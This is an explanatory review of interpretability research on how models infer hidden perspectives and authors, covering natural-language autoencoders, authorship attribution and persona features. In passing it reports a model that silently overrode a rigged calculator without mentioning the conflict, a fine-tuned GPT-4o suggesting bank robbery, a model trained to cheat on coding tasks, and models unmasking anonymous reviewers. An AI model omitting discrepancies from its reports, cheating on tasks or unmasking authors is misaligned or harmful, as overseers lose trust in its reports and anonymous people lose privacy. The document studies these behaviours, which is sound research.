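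Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once, so the team reads descriptions for recurring themes. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an independent method of tracing the computation confirmed this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team took them as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. No separate test supports either reading.

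As with repeated answers from an oracle, though, agreement between neighbouring descriptions can also come from a fixed habit of the verbalizer.

The reconstructor's error differs between true and false claims on average, but the differences are too noisy to judge individual claims. A false claim shouldn't help the reconstructor rebuild the hidden state, so deleting one should increase the error less than deleting a true one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the error grew. On average, it grew more when they deleted a true claim than a false one, and more when they deleted a false but related claim than an unrelated one.

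If true claims help more, training should gradually reduce the false ones, but in the Claude autoencoders the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Two later studies of smaller open models found that the rate rose. In Zhang and Turner's standard version, the share of true claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models and found that false or unsupported claims and writing defects rose along with the FVE.

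All these checks compare claims with the text, because there is no ground truth for what the model was inferring. This makes the error rates hard to interpret for unvoiced perspectives. Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it. "The user is a native Russian speaker" would count as unsupported for an English message, even if it described the hidden state perfectly. The invented names of Jonn Hart are different because the text contradicts them.

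### Identifying a state without explaining it

A false description can allow a perfect reconstruction, because it only has to identify the hidden state. Suppose a model has only two hidden states, (1, 0) when it takes the user for a Russian speaker and (0, 1) when it takes the user for an English speaker. The verbalizer writes "The user collects stamps" for (1, 0) and "The user keeps bees" for (0, 1). The reconstructor learns to map the first sentence to (1, 0) and the second to (0, 1). Every reconstruction is exact, so the loss is 0 and the FVE is 1, even though both descriptions are false.

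Šekrst and Geld develop this point for more realistic descriptions. Their example is a state that becomes active at words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", which the verbalizer explains as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the state from the mention of those words alone. If so, the part about softening bad news could be removed, or replaced by a claim that the model is estimating someone's social class, without affecting the score. Šekrst and Geld call the clause about the words identifying and the clause about softening bad news characterizing. Reconstruction tests whether a description picks out the right state, but only an intervention on the model can show whether the state does what the description claims.

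Changing "reward" to "penalty" changed both the reconstruction and the model's answers, so one objection is that characterizing words do matter. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word directed the reconstructor to a different region of hidden-state space, and the score depends only on the position of that region. The evidence about what the state does came from steering the model. They add that the deletion experiment tested only claims about the text, so nobody has shown that the reconstructor favours true claims about what a state does.

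Such claims are also rare. Karvonen and colleagues looked at prompt edits that changed a model's behaviour, and found an explicit statement of the cause in the autoencoder's descriptions for only 0.6% of those edits. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but readers had to guess the link between them.

The loss permits this in principle, but experiments are needed to find out how often it happens. In one, Zhang and Turner asked Claude to write false notes for the warm start, such as that a Latin American textile craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After the full training, the resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard one, but only 0.7% of its claims were true.

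This is partly because Claude still quoted the last word of the text correctly in most of the false notes. An autoencoder that began with only the paragraph about the end of the text reached 0.67. Much of the score therefore seems to depend on a small part of the description, and errors in the rest lower it only slightly.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from Anthropic's published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, changed each to a false alternative, and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference. Paraphrasing the descriptions also did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction depended on the gist of the descriptions. Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the test misses some claims that do matter.

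A LessWrong post of July 2026, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, seems to contradict this. Swapping all the names, numbers and quotations in a description for others of the same kind reduced the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style reduced it by 0.072. Yet about 90% of those specific details were already false. Both results can hold if the names together hint at the kind of text. For example, the reconstructor can use three invented American surnames to roughly identify the kind of text, so changing one makes little difference, but changing all of them removes the hint.

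Dingeto ran small artificial tests where the correct description was known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Most of this dependence disappeared when Dingeto used a reconstructor that had never been trained alongside that verbalizer, while true claims kept their effect on the reconstruction.

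Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders and found little evidence of them. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly. These tests would catch a code in the word order or phrasing but miss one made of false facts, because a false claim such as "The user collects stamps" means the same thing in French.

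### Attempts to make the descriptions more accurate

The most direct remedy is to reward accuracy. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* adds a fact-checking score to the verbalizer's training. The score is the share of names, numbers and other specific details in the description that also appear in the source text. Over 800 further training steps on Qwen3.6-27B, the average score rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42.

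This shows that many of the invented names were unnecessary. But the check accepts only exact matches, so it rewards copying from the text. If a description of an English message correctly says "Russian", the check could count that as an error. Lek and colleagues warn that supervising descriptions with the source text would steer them away from information that only the hidden state contains, which would include any unvoiced perspective.

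Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model instead. It trains small linear classifiers together with the model, so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its hidden states. In the artificial tests, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The target model's prediction loss rose by only 0.001. On Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, 44% of the words the verbalizer reported were in the text, compared with 6% without RECAP.

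A separate probe did better than the verbalizer, scoring true claims above false ones in 96% of comparisons, up from 82% without RECAP. In another test, an adversary replaced true words in a description with false ones, chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. The probe still ranked true above false in 95% of comparisons, while the probe for the ordinary model fell to chance.

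RECAP requires someone to choose the facts in advance and build them into training, so it can't find a perspective that nobody thought of. It also guarantees only that the facts can be read from the hidden states, not that they affect the model's behaviour. When Dingeto patched the hidden states that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

Lek and colleagues kept the target model and the unsupervised approach, and changed what counts as a good reconstruction. The standard loss has a blind spot, because the reconstructor must commit to a single best guess. Suppose a story's hidden state can take four values. The narrator loves Mr Hale (1, 0), hates him (−1, 0), is rich (0, 1) or is poor (0, −1), all equally likely. "The narrator has strong feelings about Mr Hale" excludes two of the four. But love and hatred average to (0, 0), the same as all four states together, so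 the best single guess is no better than before. For guesses of length 1, the lowest expected loss is

2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of the states that fit the description. Here μ is zero with or without the description, so the loss is 2 in both cases and a true, useful sentence earns nothing.

In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the hidden state and uses the description to help remove the noise. Suppose the true state is love, (1, 0), and the noisy copy, which is 0.8 times that state plus random noise of strength 0.6, is (0.5, 0.5). Love and wealth fit this copy equally well, so without a description the best estimate is about (0.40, 0.40), with a squared error of 0.52. The sentence about strong feelings rules out wealth, which moves the best estimate to (0.80, 0) and reduces the error to 0.04. Training repeats this at many noise levels and rewards the verbalizer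 for descriptions that reduce the error.

The table compares the standard method with Flow-NLA on the three models. Unsupported claims include those that the text contradicts. The last column shows how accurately another language model answered questions about the text using only the description.

| Model | Training | Unsupported claims | Writing defects per description | Accuracy on questions about the text |
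|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims by 9 to 17 percentage points with almost no loss of accuracy, but most claims were still unsupported. For two of the three target models, the descriptions were slightly less useful for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, but for Gemma they were slightly more useful. Lek and colleagues point out that the new reward still favours whatever helps recover the hidden state, so it doesn't guarantee true claims either.

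Šekrst and Geld propose that the descriptions list identifying claims and characterizing claims in separate fields, along with the known rate of false claims about the text, which they treat as a minimum for the error rate of claims about the model. They also propose an automatic check that edits a characterizing claim and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can use the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model, as in the rhyme experiment, and compare the result with what the claim predicts.

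For the narrator who counts pills, a researcher could change "is poisoning Mr Hale" to "is looking after Mr Hale", add the resulting direction to the hidden state and count how often Mr Hale dies in the continuations. As with any steering, fewer deaths would show that the direction can affect the story, but not that the model was already using it.

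## What do models reveal when asked who wrote a text?

The methods described so far all need access to hidden states. The simplest alternative is to give the model a text and ask who wrote it. Anyone can do this, even with a commercial chatbot whose hidden states are secret. The reply is also a readout, but the target model produces it only when asked.

### Two ways to ask

When a user asks an assistant to describe the author of a passage, the reply depends on the assistant's post-training as well as the model's guess about the author. The assistant may refuse, hedge or give a flattering description.

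A base model only continues text, so a researcher adds an unfinished sentence after the passage, such as "The author of the passage above is". The model then predicts how someone commenting on the passage, perhaps a teacher setting an exercise or an editor introducing an anthology, would finish the sentence. Commentators mostly discuss published authors, so for the passage about counting pills the model may well continue with "a crime novelist", even if it represents the narrator as a nurse.

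The continuation format gives a probability for every possible answer. In the bridge example, an assistant that has to name one author would probably choose the engineer, and the readout would omit the inspector, while the probabilities could show both. *Language Models Model Us* combines the two formats. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo, a chat model, about 300 words from essays by users of the dating site OKCupid. They asked, for example, whether the author was male or female, and recorded the probability of each label instead of a single answer.

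Both formats presuppose an author. A typical prompt, printed in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), gives the model the role of an expert investigator, attributes the comments to "one author" and asks for three guesses. The model would probably still describe one person if two people had written the comments.

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models which human wrote a text and requested a best answer even when the models were unsure. A commercial detector flagged 770 of 1,559 published peer reviews as AI-generated. The models named the official reviewer for only 1–4% of these. They rarely declined to answer, so most of their other answers named people who had nothing to do with the review.

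Models also tend to accept false premises in other kinds of question. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) found that models that reason step by step before answering failed to challenge 26–42% of false claims about health, science and general knowledge. The premise that a text has one human author is much easier to miss than a false medical claim. A prompt can at least allow the answer "no single author", and a researcher can check whether the model ever gives it for sentences from several writers.

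### From personal details to names

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how much models could infer about the writers of 5,814 Reddit comments from 520 profiles. The researchers labeled attributes such as age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. In one example, the writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers often make this manoeuvre. After an anonymisation tool removed place names and similar details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

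The researchers inferred the labels from the comments, with help from forum names and, for hard cases, web searches. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with careful human readers, who may have been wrong about the writers.

Current models can often name the writer of a text. Desai and colleagues tested them on 15,136 never-published reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Given a single review, without web access or a list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55.5% of the time. The researchers also asked the model to rate how familiar it was with each reviewer's name. It named the right reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated as most familiar and for none of those by people it rated as unfamiliar.

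Models may identify some authors by knowing who works on which topic. For 34 recent papers, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the topic keywords and asked for two people who work on the problem. One of the two was an author of the paper 12% of the time, or 53% when the model was given the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and asked to name an author, it was right 76% of the time.

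A model may also name an author by default, in which case its answer may reveal more about its expectations than about the text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that models could not reliably recognise their own text and mostly attributed texts to GPT or Claude, which they associated with high quality. A year later, Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But GPT-6.1 Sol still mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic, and was right for only 23% of texts across all 11 companies in the test.

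### Which answer did the seventeen-year-old write?

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tests guesses about authors whose ages are on record. It uses three handwritten answers to an extra-credit question on a college biology exam, "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man.

Lee chose answers that go against stereotypes. The 17-year-old calls happiness a concept with many interpretations and ends with "I am unsure if I am happy". The 28-year-old lists a roof, food, a car and a phone. The 45-year-old wants season tickets for ice hockey.

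Six models had to match the three answers to the three writers and state their confidence. Of the six possible matchings, one gets all three right, three get one right and two get none right, so random guessing averages one correct match. In a separate version, the models received no list of writers and had to estimate each writer's age. Lee counted an estimate for the 17-year-old as correct if it was within three years of 17 or was a range that included 17.

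| Model | Correct matches | Mean confidence | 17-year-old's answer attributed to an adult | 17-year-old's age estimated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% | 0% |

The last three models did no better than chance, but their mean confidence ranged from 73% to 88%. They usually attributed the 17-year-old's answer to the 28-year-old woman, apparently because they took formal, cautious writing as a sign of age. Only Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12). Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. Stated confidence was more informative in Desai and colleagues' tests, where Fable 5.2 named the right person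 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of at least 25%.

A few words of context changed which author the models inferred. When Lee introduced the texts as answers from "a community-college biology final", Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Calling them "a written survey" did not cause a similar drop. A reminder that people adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, but did not measurably help the three weakest models.

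After 603 of the matching sessions, Lee revealed the right answers and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek sounded the most self-critical. Its explanations used the word "stereotype" or a related form in 68 of 114 sessions, and 108 began with thanks to the user. Yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence when the texts came without context. The study can't show whether explaining a mistake corrects it, because Lee didn't repeat the task after the explanation and the models kept no memory between sessions.

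Three short texts on one topic are too few to show how often models misjudge age. Lee didn't test human readers on the same task, and nobody can now produce the signed originals to confirm the ages.

A wrong guess can still faithfully report the author the model inferred, but Lee's accuracy figures don't measure this. Fable 5 matched the 17-year-old's text to the right person in 33 of 36 sessions when given a list of writers, but estimated the age correctly only 26% of the time. This gap raises doubts about which answer to trust. The list let Fable 5 compare three texts and rule out two people, so at least some of the inference depended on the question.

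### One persona judges another's text

A researcher can also give the model a persona and ask if it wrote a text, instead of asking for a description. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) did this with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and Shakespeare. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each persona. Then, as each persona and as the plain Assistant, it judged whether it had written each summary.

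The result is a matrix with 23 rows for the judging personas and 22 columns for the writing personas. Each cell contains the average probability of the answer "Me" rather than "Someone else". When the same persona wrote and judged, the average was 0.78, and no other persona gave "Me" a higher probability for a text than the persona that wrote it.

In the other cells, the personas fall into two groups. Assistant-like personas, such as the librarian and the professor, often claim one another's texts. Distinctive personas, such as the pirate and the dragon, do the same, but personas rarely claim texts from the other group. One persona can also claim another's texts more often than the reverse, as these examples show. The two Assistant figures come from a smaller test with ten personas.

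| Judging persona | Writing persona | Probability of "Me" |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Librarian | 0.89 |
| Assistant | Pirate | 0.05 |
| Pirate | Dragon | 0.97 |
| Dragon | Pirate | 0.30 |
| Dragon | Poet | 0.96 |
| Poet | Dragon | 0.18 |

The model had no memory of writing the summaries, so the answer "Me" can only mean that the text resembles what it would write. When answering as the Assistant, it was also about as likely to answer "Me" for the base model's summaries as for its own.

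To explain the pattern, G. measured how uncertain the model was about each next token while it read a summary under a given persona. The measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

summed over all possible next tokens. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability. The Assistant was less likely to claim a persona's text the more its own entropy on that text exceeded the entropy of the persona that wrote it (correlation −0.81).

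For distinctive judges, a comparison with the writer's entropy didn't predict the answers. A comparison with the Assistant's did:

advantage = H(Assistant reading the text) − H(judge reading the text).

Suppose the Assistant reads a poet's summary with an average entropy of 1.8 and the dragon reads it with 1.0. The dragon's advantage is the difference, 0.8, which makes the dragon more likely to answer "Me". G. then replaced the Assistant in this formula with each of the 22 other personas. The Assistant was among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive judges, but it ranked only 15th to 22nd out of 23 for Assistant-like judges.

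G. suggests that the model compares "this persona wrote it" with "the Assistant wrote it", because a persona prompt moves the hidden states away from the Assistant's, which remain available to it. This is speculative because the evidence is correlational and comes from one model. In a separate experiment, G. shifted hidden states along an entropy-related direction, only at the tokens before the summary, and the probability of "Me" for human-written summaries rose from 0.16 to 0.71. The answer about authorship can therefore change substantially without any change to the text.

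### An answer worked out afterwards

All these answers have the same weakness as evidence about an unvoiced perspective. When asked about a text, the model can attend to all of it and reach conclusions it had not reached while writing. If the last line of a story reveals that the person counting pills is a poisoner, the model will answer accordingly, whether or not it represented a poisoner at the first line. Cutting the text off earlier removes the later clues, but the model can still draw new conclusions from what remains.

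If asked why it answered the despondent user in Russian, for example, Claude might have cited the mention of vodka, but it still answered in Russian when the message named a different drink.

How much a model reasons also affects its answer. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to name the Reddit users behind a set of comments. For users it rated as slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% with the least reasoning to 38% with the most. For very familiar users, it stayed at about 88–89%. More reasoning doesn't add information to the comments, so the model must have worked out many of the extra names after it was asked.

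G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found more direct evidence in the same Llama model. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but wrote the opening of its reply themselves ("Haggis is"). When asked whether someone else had started its answer, the model often detected that they had.

After the reply was complete, the researchers replaced the information that attention reads from the user's message with information from a request to describe haggis. Before the swap, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 on five topics. The swap reduced this to below 0.01 on four of them and to 0.16 on the fifth. The researchers could also make the model report interference that had not happened.

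A change made after the reply could reverse the verdict, so the model can't simply have stored it while writing. It apparently compared the reply with its earlier intention when asked. That intention was in the hidden states all along, and while the model wrote, the opening it hadn't written made it less certain about its next words. But G. and Lindsey found that this uncertainty and the later verdict relied on different mechanisms. So a correct answer about the past can come from a process that played no part in the writing.

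The answer also depends on whether the model is honest and whether it replies at all. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through the programming tool Claude Code, but for only 14 through a direct connection. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model has inferred nothing. Even a model that replies may be unable to put its inference into words, which may be why Choi and colleagues' trained reader did better than direct questions at identifying a user's gender.

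### Testing a description against the model's predictions

The following illustrative check uses invented numbers. It compares the reported author with the predictions the model makes before anyone asks about the author.

1. Run the text through the model and record its probabilities for the next word at several points.
2. Ask the model to describe the author.
3. In a new session, put that description before the same text and record the probabilities again.
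4. Measure how far they moved.

If the model had already inferred this author, the description should tell it little that is new. Suppose that it gives weight w to a nurse as the author of the passage about pills and the remaining weight to a crime novelist. The nurse would write a certain next word with probability a, and the novelist with probability b. If the model fully believes the description "written by a nurse", the probability of that word moves from wa + (1 − w)b to a, which is a shift of

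(1 − w)(a − b).

The table applies this to two words. "Slept" could follow "That night he", and "chart" follows "wrote the total on the".

| Next word | Weight on nurse | If nurse | If novelist | Without description | With description | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "slept" | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| "slept" | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| "chart" | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.584 | 0.60 | 0.016 |

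The small shift in the first row is consistent with the report, because the model already favoured the nurse. The shift in the last row is even smaller, although the model favoured the novelist there. Both authors would write "chart", so that word can't distinguish between them. The shift would also be small if the model ignored the description, or if the description was as vague as "someone who writes clearly".

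A rival description helps separate these cases. In the first row, "written by a crime novelist" would lower the probability of "slept" from 0.64 to 0.10. For "chart", both descriptions would have almost no effect, so the word is useless for the test.

G. ran a real experiment with a similar design. Llama answered a question about the night sky as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. G. then measured the surprisal of each token in these answers (higher for less probable tokens) under the original persona prompt and under "You are a helpful assistant". At first, average surprisal was two to three times as high under the assistant prompt, but the gap had narrowed considerably by the 80th token. Late in a long text, even a wrong description may barely change the predictions, because the model can rely on the preceding text instead. The check is most informative near the start,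 although the model may not have inferred an author by then.

A large shift doesn't prove the report wrong either. The description may add a true detail that the model hadn't inferred, or a chat model may treat it as an instruction to play a nurse. Descriptions also lose information. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) reports that models identified authors less accurately from written descriptions of their style than from samples of their writing.

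Even if the reported description barely changes the model's predictions and every rival description changes them a lot, the check shows only that the model predicts words as if the described author had written the text. It can't show whether the hidden states contain a separate representation of the author.

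## Does the persona active inside a model match the one in its text?

Asking a model about a text's author gives an answer only after the text is finished. A persona vector allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can score the hidden states at every token and check each score against what the text shows at that point.

### A score at every token

The two sets of hidden states behind a persona vector usually come from replies that a model writes under opposite instructions, such as "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline". At a chosen layer, researchers compute

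v = (average with the persona) − (average without it).

They then score a later hidden state h by how far it extends in the direction of v:

score = (v · h) / ‖v‖,

where v · h multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers. They average (4, 5) over the planner replies and (1, 1) over the others, so the difference v is (3, 4), with length 5. In a new reply, the hidden state at one token is (2, 1), which gives a planner score of (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. At the next token it is (1, 3), which raises the score to (3 + 12) / 5 = 3. A state of (4, −3) is as long as v but scores (12 − 12) / 5 = 0 because it is perpendicular to v. The planner score can't detect anything that lies in that direction.

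The vector contains every average difference between the two sets of replies. If the planner replies also had more numbered lists, any numbered list could raise the planner score.

Steering tests show that some persona vectors affect the trait in their name. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering strength correlated above 0.9 with the model's score on a personality questionnaire for most traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds a control by randomly swapping the "with" and "without" labels before subtracting. At the same strength, the real sycophancy vector raised a model's sycophancy score to 42.5, while shuffled and random vectors mostly lowered it. But these tests don't show that a high score in an ordinary reply means the persona is active there.

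### Eight personas in one chain of reasoning

In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tracked eight persona scores in ordinary replies while models reasoned about a question. They call the resulting set of curves a "polylogue" and stress that the term doesn't imply separate agents or voices inside the model.

The personas come from Alan Schoenfeld's 1985 theory of mathematical problem solving. An interpreter restates the problem, an analyst looks for its structure, a planner outlines an approach, and a solver carries it out. An explorer tries alternatives, a verifier checks results, a monitor notices confusion, and an arbiter commits to an answer. Four open models answered multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. Three were trained to reason at length before answering, and the fourth, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, is an ordinary chat model.

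The first test compared the scores with the text. Another language model labeled the persona shown in each paragraph. The researchers ranked the eight personas by their average score in that paragraph and gave 1 point if the labeled persona came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. If the labeled persona came first, second and fourth in three paragraphs, the average would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 ≈ 0.58. Random rankings average 0.34. A baseline that is harder to beat ignores the hidden states and always ranks the personas by how common their labels are.

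| Model | Match with text, frequency baseline | Match with text, persona scores | Correct answers, unsteered | Correct answers, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.35 | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.49 | 0.54 | 53.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.51 | 0.47 | 44.4% | 48.8% |

The persona scores beat random rankings on all four models, though only by 0.35 to 0.34 on Qwen. They beat the frequency baseline on two models, narrowly in DeepSeek's case. Giving each paragraph a single label may understate the agreement, since one paragraph can contain both exploration and verification.

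In the second test, a classifier used the persona scores to predict whether the model's final answer was correct. The classifier was right 61–81% of the time, depending on the model. Scores along eight random directions worked about as well, so this accuracy didn't depend on using directions that represented personas.

Herrmann and colleagues argue that the persona scores are still easier to interpret. In DeepSeek, the strongest predictor was the monitor score at the last token. High scores tended to go with wrong answers, as if the model were still uncertain. Truncation may be a simpler explanation. The researchers limited responses to 3,072 tokens, and a response that hit the limit would stop mid-reasoning, often without an answer. This would also link high monitor scores at the last token to wrong answers, and it would fit the finding that last-token scores mattered most in the three reasoning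 models but were not among the top five predictors in Qwen.

For the third test, the researchers took the strongest predictors for each model and steered it towards or away from those personas in the matching paragraphs. Out of 504 questions per model, three models answered about 4, 11 and 22 more correctly, while Phi answered about 73 fewer correctly. The difference between two independent samples of this size has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, or 15 questions, so the two smaller gains could easily be chance.

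The team chose the steering layer and strength in an earlier phase, using four personas. Only one of these, the solver, was among the final eight. They steered Phi at the strongest of the five settings they had tried. The steering may have damaged Phi's writing or strengthened a persona at the wrong moment. Herrmann and colleagues recommend reading the steered responses to find out.

### Silent exploring or a misleading name?

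The reasoning models try out alternatives between restating the question and committing to an answer, but Qwen hardly ever does so in its text. Yet Qwen's explorer and analyst scores stay high through the middle of its responses, much as they do in the other models.

This could be an unvoiced perspective, with Qwen weighing alternatives that it never writes down. Or the explorer direction may be mislabeled, and might track something that all four models do in the middle of a response, such as working with the details of a question. Herrmann and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

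The evidence so far favours the second. Qwen's scores matched its text worst of all the models, barely better than random rankings. If the scores can hardly identify the personas visible in its text, they are poor evidence of hidden ones.

The directions also overlap. Suppose the solver vector in the two-number example is (4, 3). A hidden state of (3, 4), which points exactly along the planner vector, scores 5 for the planner and 4.8 for the solver. The solver appears to be active although nothing specific to it is present. To measure such overlap, Herrmann and colleagues use the effective rank,

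r = (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴,

where each σ² is the share of the vectors' total squared length along one independent direction. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), these values are 49 and 1, so r = 50² / (49² + 1²) ≈ 1.04. The two personas amount to little more than one direction. The eight real personas had an effective rank of between 1.85 and 3.74, which helps explain why random directions predicted correct answers about as well. The researchers corrected for overlap before comparing scores with the text, so it can't account for the weak match there.

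Removing the explorer direction from Qwen's hidden states would be a good test of whether it explores silently. If Qwen compares alternatives in those states, removing this direction should make its answers worse than removing a random one would, mostly on questions where comparing alternatives helps.

### A villain found before it had a name

Herrmann and colleagues named their personas first and then looked for the directions. OpenAI researchers found the directions first, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers decide what it stands for afterwards.

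In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why a model that learns one narrow bad behavior can become malicious in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as car maintenance. The resulting model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

The researchers compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then steered with each one to measure its effect on misalignment, which they defined as malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Feature 10, which they called the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In both cases, they limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of the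 answers became incoherent.

Three observations support the label. The documents that activate the feature most are mainly toxic speech by morally dubious characters. The feature is also strongly active on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to adopt a persona. Strengthening the feature made GPT-4o answer in the style of a comic-book villain. If the feature only detected toxic language, that could explain the documents but would not by itself explain this change in style.

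The feature only partly describes the fine-tuned models. Strengthening it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's mix of bad behaviours. Several of the other nine strong features concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

The feature's activity could rise before the text visibly changed. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, it rose substantially at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for computer code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored 0% on the same misalignment evaluation.

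This is better evidence of an unvoiced persona than Qwen's explorer score, because steering had already linked the feature to the behaviour that appeared later. But a score of 0% on 44 test prompts doesn't rule out misaligned answers to other prompts. The rise at 5% may also be only a slight shift towards the persona, too weak to affect what the model writes.

### What remains of the Assistant in a talking dog

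A model that plays a character may also keep features of its usual persona. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared three situations in the small model Gemma-3-4B: answering as the Assistant, playing one of four characters in a chat, and writing a story. The characters were Jamy, a janitor in a CD shop; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and a dog called Poppy.

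The researchers collected 42,500 samples and looked at features at the tokens between speaking turns and at the words "you" and "I". They kept features that were active often enough, differed between situations and had a consistent effect when strengthened or weakened. They named each feature after its effect.

The chat characters shared many features with the Assistant. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and all four characters. Another, which makes a speaker describe itself as artificial, was active in 47–98.9% of samples, depending on the character. In stories, nearly all features of this kind were active in at most 2.2% of samples. Danilov and colleagues conclude that the model builds chat characters, but not story characters, on top of the Assistant. This fits Beckmann and Butlin's suggestion that personas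 share most of their circuitry and that persona vectors only adjust it.

Poppy's text may consist of barking and tail-wagging while some of the Assistant's features remain active. At least one of these shows in the text, because Poppy validates the user's feelings, though in an excited dog's voice. The feature for being artificial is more likely to be unvoiced, but the researchers named it by steering the model with it at twice its highest natural level, and it may do very little at its normal level.

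The contrast with stories may also come partly from the prompts. Users told the chat characters about their feelings, but in the story condition they only asked for a story, so the model had less to validate. A fairer comparison would put Poppy in both a chat and a story.

As a control, Danilov and colleagues also steered the model with 150 random directions. Of these, 86 had a consistent effect, and none made the model behave more like the Assistant. If random directions did this as often as the selected features, about three or four of the 86 would have done so. The result therefore supports the label only weakly.

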